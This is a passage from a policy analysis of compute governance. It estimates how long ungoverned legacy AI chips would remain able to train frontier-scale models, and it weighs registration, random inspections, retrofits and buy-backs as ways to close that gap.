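A large ungoverned share of frontier compute would be hard to sustain. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a cluster big enough for a leading run when governed chips first ship would provide only about a fifth of the compute needed for one a year later. A developer could combine several old clusters or accept a smaller model. It could also hide the work, and official figures would then overstate the governed share.

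A slump in chip purchases could cause a much longer delay. If deliveries halved in July 2030 and stayed at that level, the stock crossover would move from February 2032 to January 2034. Developers would also replace their fleets more slowly, which could delay the frontier crossover by up to 19 months. That delay would be shorter if developers reserved their few new chips for training, since one cluster can be enough for the largest run.

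If deliveries instead ran at half their expected rate in the year before July 2030 and then returned to trend, fewer legacy chips would be in service, so the stock crossover would come about a month sooner. A slump that started earlier and never fully reversed would be closer to the slow-growth case.

The effect of a **pause in frontier training** depends on when it starts. If developers stopped new frontier runs for a year from July 2030 but kept receiving chips, governed chips would make up about 39% of their fleets by the end of the pause, more than enough for a leading run. If developers then trained on those chips and published eight months after the pause ended, the frontier crossover would come in March 2032, only a month later than without the pause.

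A one-year pause from July 2031 would delay the crossover by nearly a year, because it would stop the training runs that were about to bring governed chips into the majority. Developers' stock of chips would keep turning over during the pause if purchases continued, and about 80% of their computing power would be governed by the end. Governments could also make governed chips a condition for resuming, in which case the crossover would happen with the first models trained after the pause.

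**AI-accelerated chip design** would probably bring both dates forward. The base case allows about 43 months from December 2026 to first shipments, with the last 14 or so for fabrication, testing and volume production. If AI halved the other 29 months, the feature would ship more than a year earlier and both crossovers would come around the end of 2030. Faster design would not by itself shorten the time in the factory, and security engineers would still need to test the feature against physical attacks.

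Better chip performance would have less effect. Dean expects the average chip made in 2027 to be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 with AI's help and 2.2 times without it. A similar 9% improvement in governed chips would bring the stock crossover forward by less than a month. If legacy designs got the improvement first, governed chips would have a larger stock to outgrow.

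## What the older, ungoverned chips could still train

By Epoch AI's sales estimates, the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That is less than 5% of all the computing power sold by mid-2026, but it could still train about ten models the size of Grok 4 at the same time.

### The reference run

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Large training runs achieve only part of that, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 therefore performs

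989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Dividing that by the number of operations each H100 could contribute gives about 146,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the same calculation for smaller models and for a threshold of 10^27 operations. The figures for the smaller models also come from Epoch AI, and those for the two OpenAI models are rough.

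| Training run | Operations | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 8,800 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 19,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 |
| Next threshold | 10^27 | 293,000 |

Somebody has probably trained a larger model than Grok 4 by now. GPT-6 Astra's cluster would have performed 8.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at the same utilization. But OpenAI has not published the run's length or compute, so Grok 4 remains the better reference. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10^27 before June 2027.

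An owner who can train for longer needs fewer chips. Over nine months, about 54,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a Grok 4-sized run. Epoch AI's estimate of how long a run is worth continuing depends on how fast hardware and training methods improve and budgets grow, because a developer who starts later benefits from all three. An owner who cannot get new chips has less to gain by waiting and might accept a run of a year or more.

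### How much would remain in service

About 33 million H100-equivalents existed in mid-2026, and none had a hardened governance feature. If the stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, it will reach about 1.3 billion by July 2030, the base-case date for the first governed shipments. A Grok 4-sized run would need about 0.01% of that stock.

The next table projects the legacy stock for four of the earlier scenarios, in millions of H100-equivalents. It includes the legacy chips that US designers ship during the ramp, but leaves out chips that Chinese designers make after the start date.

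| First governed shipments | Legacy stock at the start | Three years later, three-year life | Three years later, six-year life | Six years later, six-year life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2028 (firmware license) | 130 | 15 | 137 | 15 |
| August 2029 (fast hardened feature) | 560 | 340 | 860 | 340 |
| July 2030 (base case) | 1,290 | 780 | 1,990 | 780 |
| July 2030, slow growth from 2028 | 650 | 180 | 750 | 180 |

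With a three-year life, no ungoverned chips are left six years after the start. With a six-year life, there are more of them three years after the start than at the start, because owners add more during the ramp than they retire. If owners kept their chips for nine years, the two billion in the base case would still be in service in 2036, except for those that had failed.

These projections are rough, and the build-out assumed in the base case may run short of electricity. Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 is about a quarter below the figure used here for January 2028. But even the slow-growth row leaves enough computing power in 2033 for more than a thousand Grok 4-sized training runs at once.

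Reporting only the legacy chips' share can also be misleading, because a scenario with a smaller share can have more ungoverned computing power. With a six-year life, legacy chips would make up about 10% of the world's stock in July 2033 in the base case and 30% under slow growth, yet the base case would leave more than twice as much ungoverned computing power.

For the same reason, a later start would leave a much larger legacy stock. If the base-case start slipped from July 2030 to July 2031, the stock on the start date would be 3.2 billion H100-equivalents instead of 1.3 billion, an increase of about 8% for each month of delay. Under slow growth, a year's delay would still multiply the stock by 1.6.

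### Shavit's floor

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed one of the first detailed systems for verifying rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training record that explained each snapshot. Supply-chain monitoring would make sure nobody had chips the inspectors did not know about.

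The system's weak point is the chips that already exist. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands, many without the security features the system needs, and governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. A training run on such chips leaves no snapshots. Shavit therefore concludes that untracked chips, together with less efficient training on consumer hardware, limit how small a run the system can reliably detect.

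To estimate that floor, suppose one owner controls 1% of the world's stock without the inspectors' knowledge and trains on it for 100 days. In early 2023 the largest undetected run would have been about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, less than half of GPT-4o's training compute. In mid-2026 it would have been 1.1 × 10^27, about twice Grok 4's, and in July 2030 it would be 4.4 × 10^28.

Shavit replies that older chips may gradually matter less as hardware improves, and that frontier runs, which produce the capabilities society most needs time to adapt to, are more likely to need chips that governments can monitor. This is right for a fixed set of older chips, but manufacturers have kept adding ungoverned chips since 2023, and the largest run those chips could train has grown with every year's shipments. It will start to fall relative to the frontier only after ungoverned production ends.

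If the computing power used in frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, a hidden cluster that had been just large enough for a leading run would, three years later, supply less than 1% of what such a run needs. That rate cannot last indefinitely, because starting from Grok 4, it would imply a run in July 2030 that occupied more than a third of all the computing power in the base case. If the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of computing power, the cluster would still supply 6% after three years.

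### Better training methods

The comparison with the frontier leaves out algorithmic progress. As developers find better architectures, data and training methods, they need less compute to produce a model of a given ability, so an unchanged cluster of older chips can train better models each year.

The compute needed to train a model to a fixed ability falls each year, but the rate is uncertain and depends on the ability. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level. That range reflects cheaper hardware and smaller models as well as better methods, so it can't be used for training compute. The calculation here uses two assumed rates, with the compute needed falling each year to either half or a third of the previous year's level.

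At the slower rate, matching Grok 4 in July 2030 would take about 4,600 H100-equivalents for 100 days. At the faster rate it would take about 600, roughly as many H100s as the Delta system in Illinois has. Many universities could do such a run by then, and there would be enough old chips for it under any plausible count.

The starting point may also be too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers suspect xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. If so, other developers could already have matched Grok 4 with less compute in 2025. The example also suggests that better methods do not reach every developer at once, so the owner of a hidden cluster might be limited to old methods as well as old chips.

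Aarne and Petrie answer that the same advances usually improve large models too. Developers with more compute should therefore stay ahead, and they can use their stronger models to build defenses against whatever weaker models make possible. On this view, it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves, rather than hold capabilities to a fixed limit forever.

This argument works for a military or commercial race, where being ahead is what counts, and for cyberattacks if defenders get the better models in time. It is weaker for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because it is no less dangerous when better models exist, and defenses such as vaccines take time to produce. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power might pose a serious threat. In that case they would rely on intelligence agencies and police, helped by AI, because recalling every consumer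 chip would be impractical.

### Scattered holdings

Most of the billion H100-equivalents will be busy with paying work. The rest will be spread over many owners, buildings and chip types, which makes a large synchronized run difficult. Aarne and Petrie think it will probably never be feasible to train a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers.

Dispersal is less of an obstacle for a government with several dozen medium-sized sites. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method would suit such a government if it works for frontier models. Some legacy clusters would not need to be combined with others. Colossus 1, for example, has 280,000 H100-equivalents, which makes it nearly twice the size of the reference cluster.

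### Which goals can tolerate a remainder

Old chips elsewhere do little to undermine oversight of the leading developers, who want the newest chips, train at sites that satellites can see, and usually make their models public. If these developers attest to how they trained each model, outsiders can check that every public model corresponds to a reported run, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. Even a small number of governed chips would be useful, because a developer could run verifiable safety tests of the finished model on them. However, a developer could still train an unreleased model on its own legacy clusters.

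A verified limit on all large training leaves far less room for ungoverned chips. Each party has to believe that nobody is training in secret, which is hard when the remaining chips could form thousands of clusters. Aarne and Petrie warn that such doubts could lead governments to continue an AI race in secret. A limit defined relative to the frontier becomes easier to verify as the older chips fall behind. A limit set at a fixed number of operations does not become easier to verify, at least until those chips retire, and a limit set at a fixed level of ability becomes harder to verify each year.

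A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Inspectors would have to pick out a secret run from a growing number of legal ones.

### Registration and resale

Registration is the cheapest way to reduce the problem. It removes no chips, but it makes registered chips harder to divert into a secret cluster. A registry could start with the five cloud companies that hold most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that other owners held 29% at the end of 2025. That share of the mid-2026 stock would still have been about 10 million H100-equivalents, enough for 65 reference clusters.

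Aarne and Petrie expect their proposed census to achieve very high coverage, but not perfect coverage, because governments could press companies to falsify records. They think the unaccounted-for remainder could shrink until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That may not be enough for a strict limit. To rule out one hidden reference cluster, a census could have missed no more than 0.4% of the stock in mid-2026 and, in the base case, could miss no more than 0.01% in July 2030.

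Random checks can then show whether registered chips are still where they should be. If n chips are missing and inspectors check a random fraction p of all the chips, they will find at least one missing with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula that Aarne and Petrie apply to factory testing. With 146,000 H100s missing, checking one chip in 48,000, or about 90 of the roughly 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold, gives a 95% chance of finding one. If better methods reduced the cluster needed to 600 chips, inspectors would have to check one in 200, or more than 21,000, for the same chance.

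Ordinary failures complicate these checks. Between 43,000 and 172,000 of those 4.3 million chips would fail permanently each year at a failure rate of 1% to 4%. An owner could therefore hide a whole reference cluster by reporting its chips as broken. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed governed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and legacy chips would need the same treatment. An owner could also claim that chips were awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only about 16 million were operating, so a warehouse full of idle chips is not suspicious in itself.

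Controls on resale matter because chips become harder to trace each time they change hands. Shavit's directory would record every sale and every damaged chip. Many chips may already be evading existing export controls. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, or fewer if the price included the rest of the server. This one route may have carried most of a reference cluster in two years.

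Aarne and Petrie would also let an international body restrict or ban large clusters of ungoverned chips, and tighten the limit if oversight proved weak. This suits older chips because their owners can keep using them for small jobs. Inspectors can look for a large cluster without relying on the chips themselves, but only in buildings they already know about.

### Retrofits and the cost of a buy-back

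Owners should resist retrofits less than scrapping, because retrofits let them keep using their chips. The best candidates are recent chips in large clusters, because they have many years of service left and one visit covers thousands of them. Retrofits do little about chips that owners are hiding.

A buy-back removes the chips altogether. Epoch AI uses a price of $25,000 for a new H100, and used H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. At half the new price, or $12,500 each, the 146,000 H100s in a reference cluster would cost about $1.8 billion, and all 4.3 million H100s and H200s would cost $54 billion. Epoch estimates that the chips sold in 2022 and 2023, including A100s and TPUs, cost about $42 billion new, so buying them back at half price would cost $21 billion.

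Owners would probably refuse those prices in late 2026. At current rents, an H100 earns about $19,000 a year more than it costs to run, so $12,500 is less than eight months of that surplus. Paying the full new price would double the bill, to $3.7 billion for a reference cluster and $108 billion for all H100s and H200s. A large buyer would also push up prices in the thin market for used chips.

Waiting until governed chips ship would make a complete buy-back far more expensive. A B200 cost about $37,000 in 2025, or $14,600 per H100-equivalent. If performance per dollar kept improving 49% a year, a new H100-equivalent would cost about $2,000 in mid-2030. Buying back the base case's 1.3 billion legacy H100-equivalents at half that price would cost about $1.3 trillion. This estimate is probably too low, since most of those chips would be less than a year old and worth more than half the price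 of new ones.

A standing offer to buy chips that large clouds are about to retire would be much cheaper. By then a chip brings in little revenue, and its owner has to dispose of it. It is also about to leave a known building for a resale market where inspectors could lose track of it. The program would have to outbid brokers and smaller clouds, but only for the chips that came up for sale each year.
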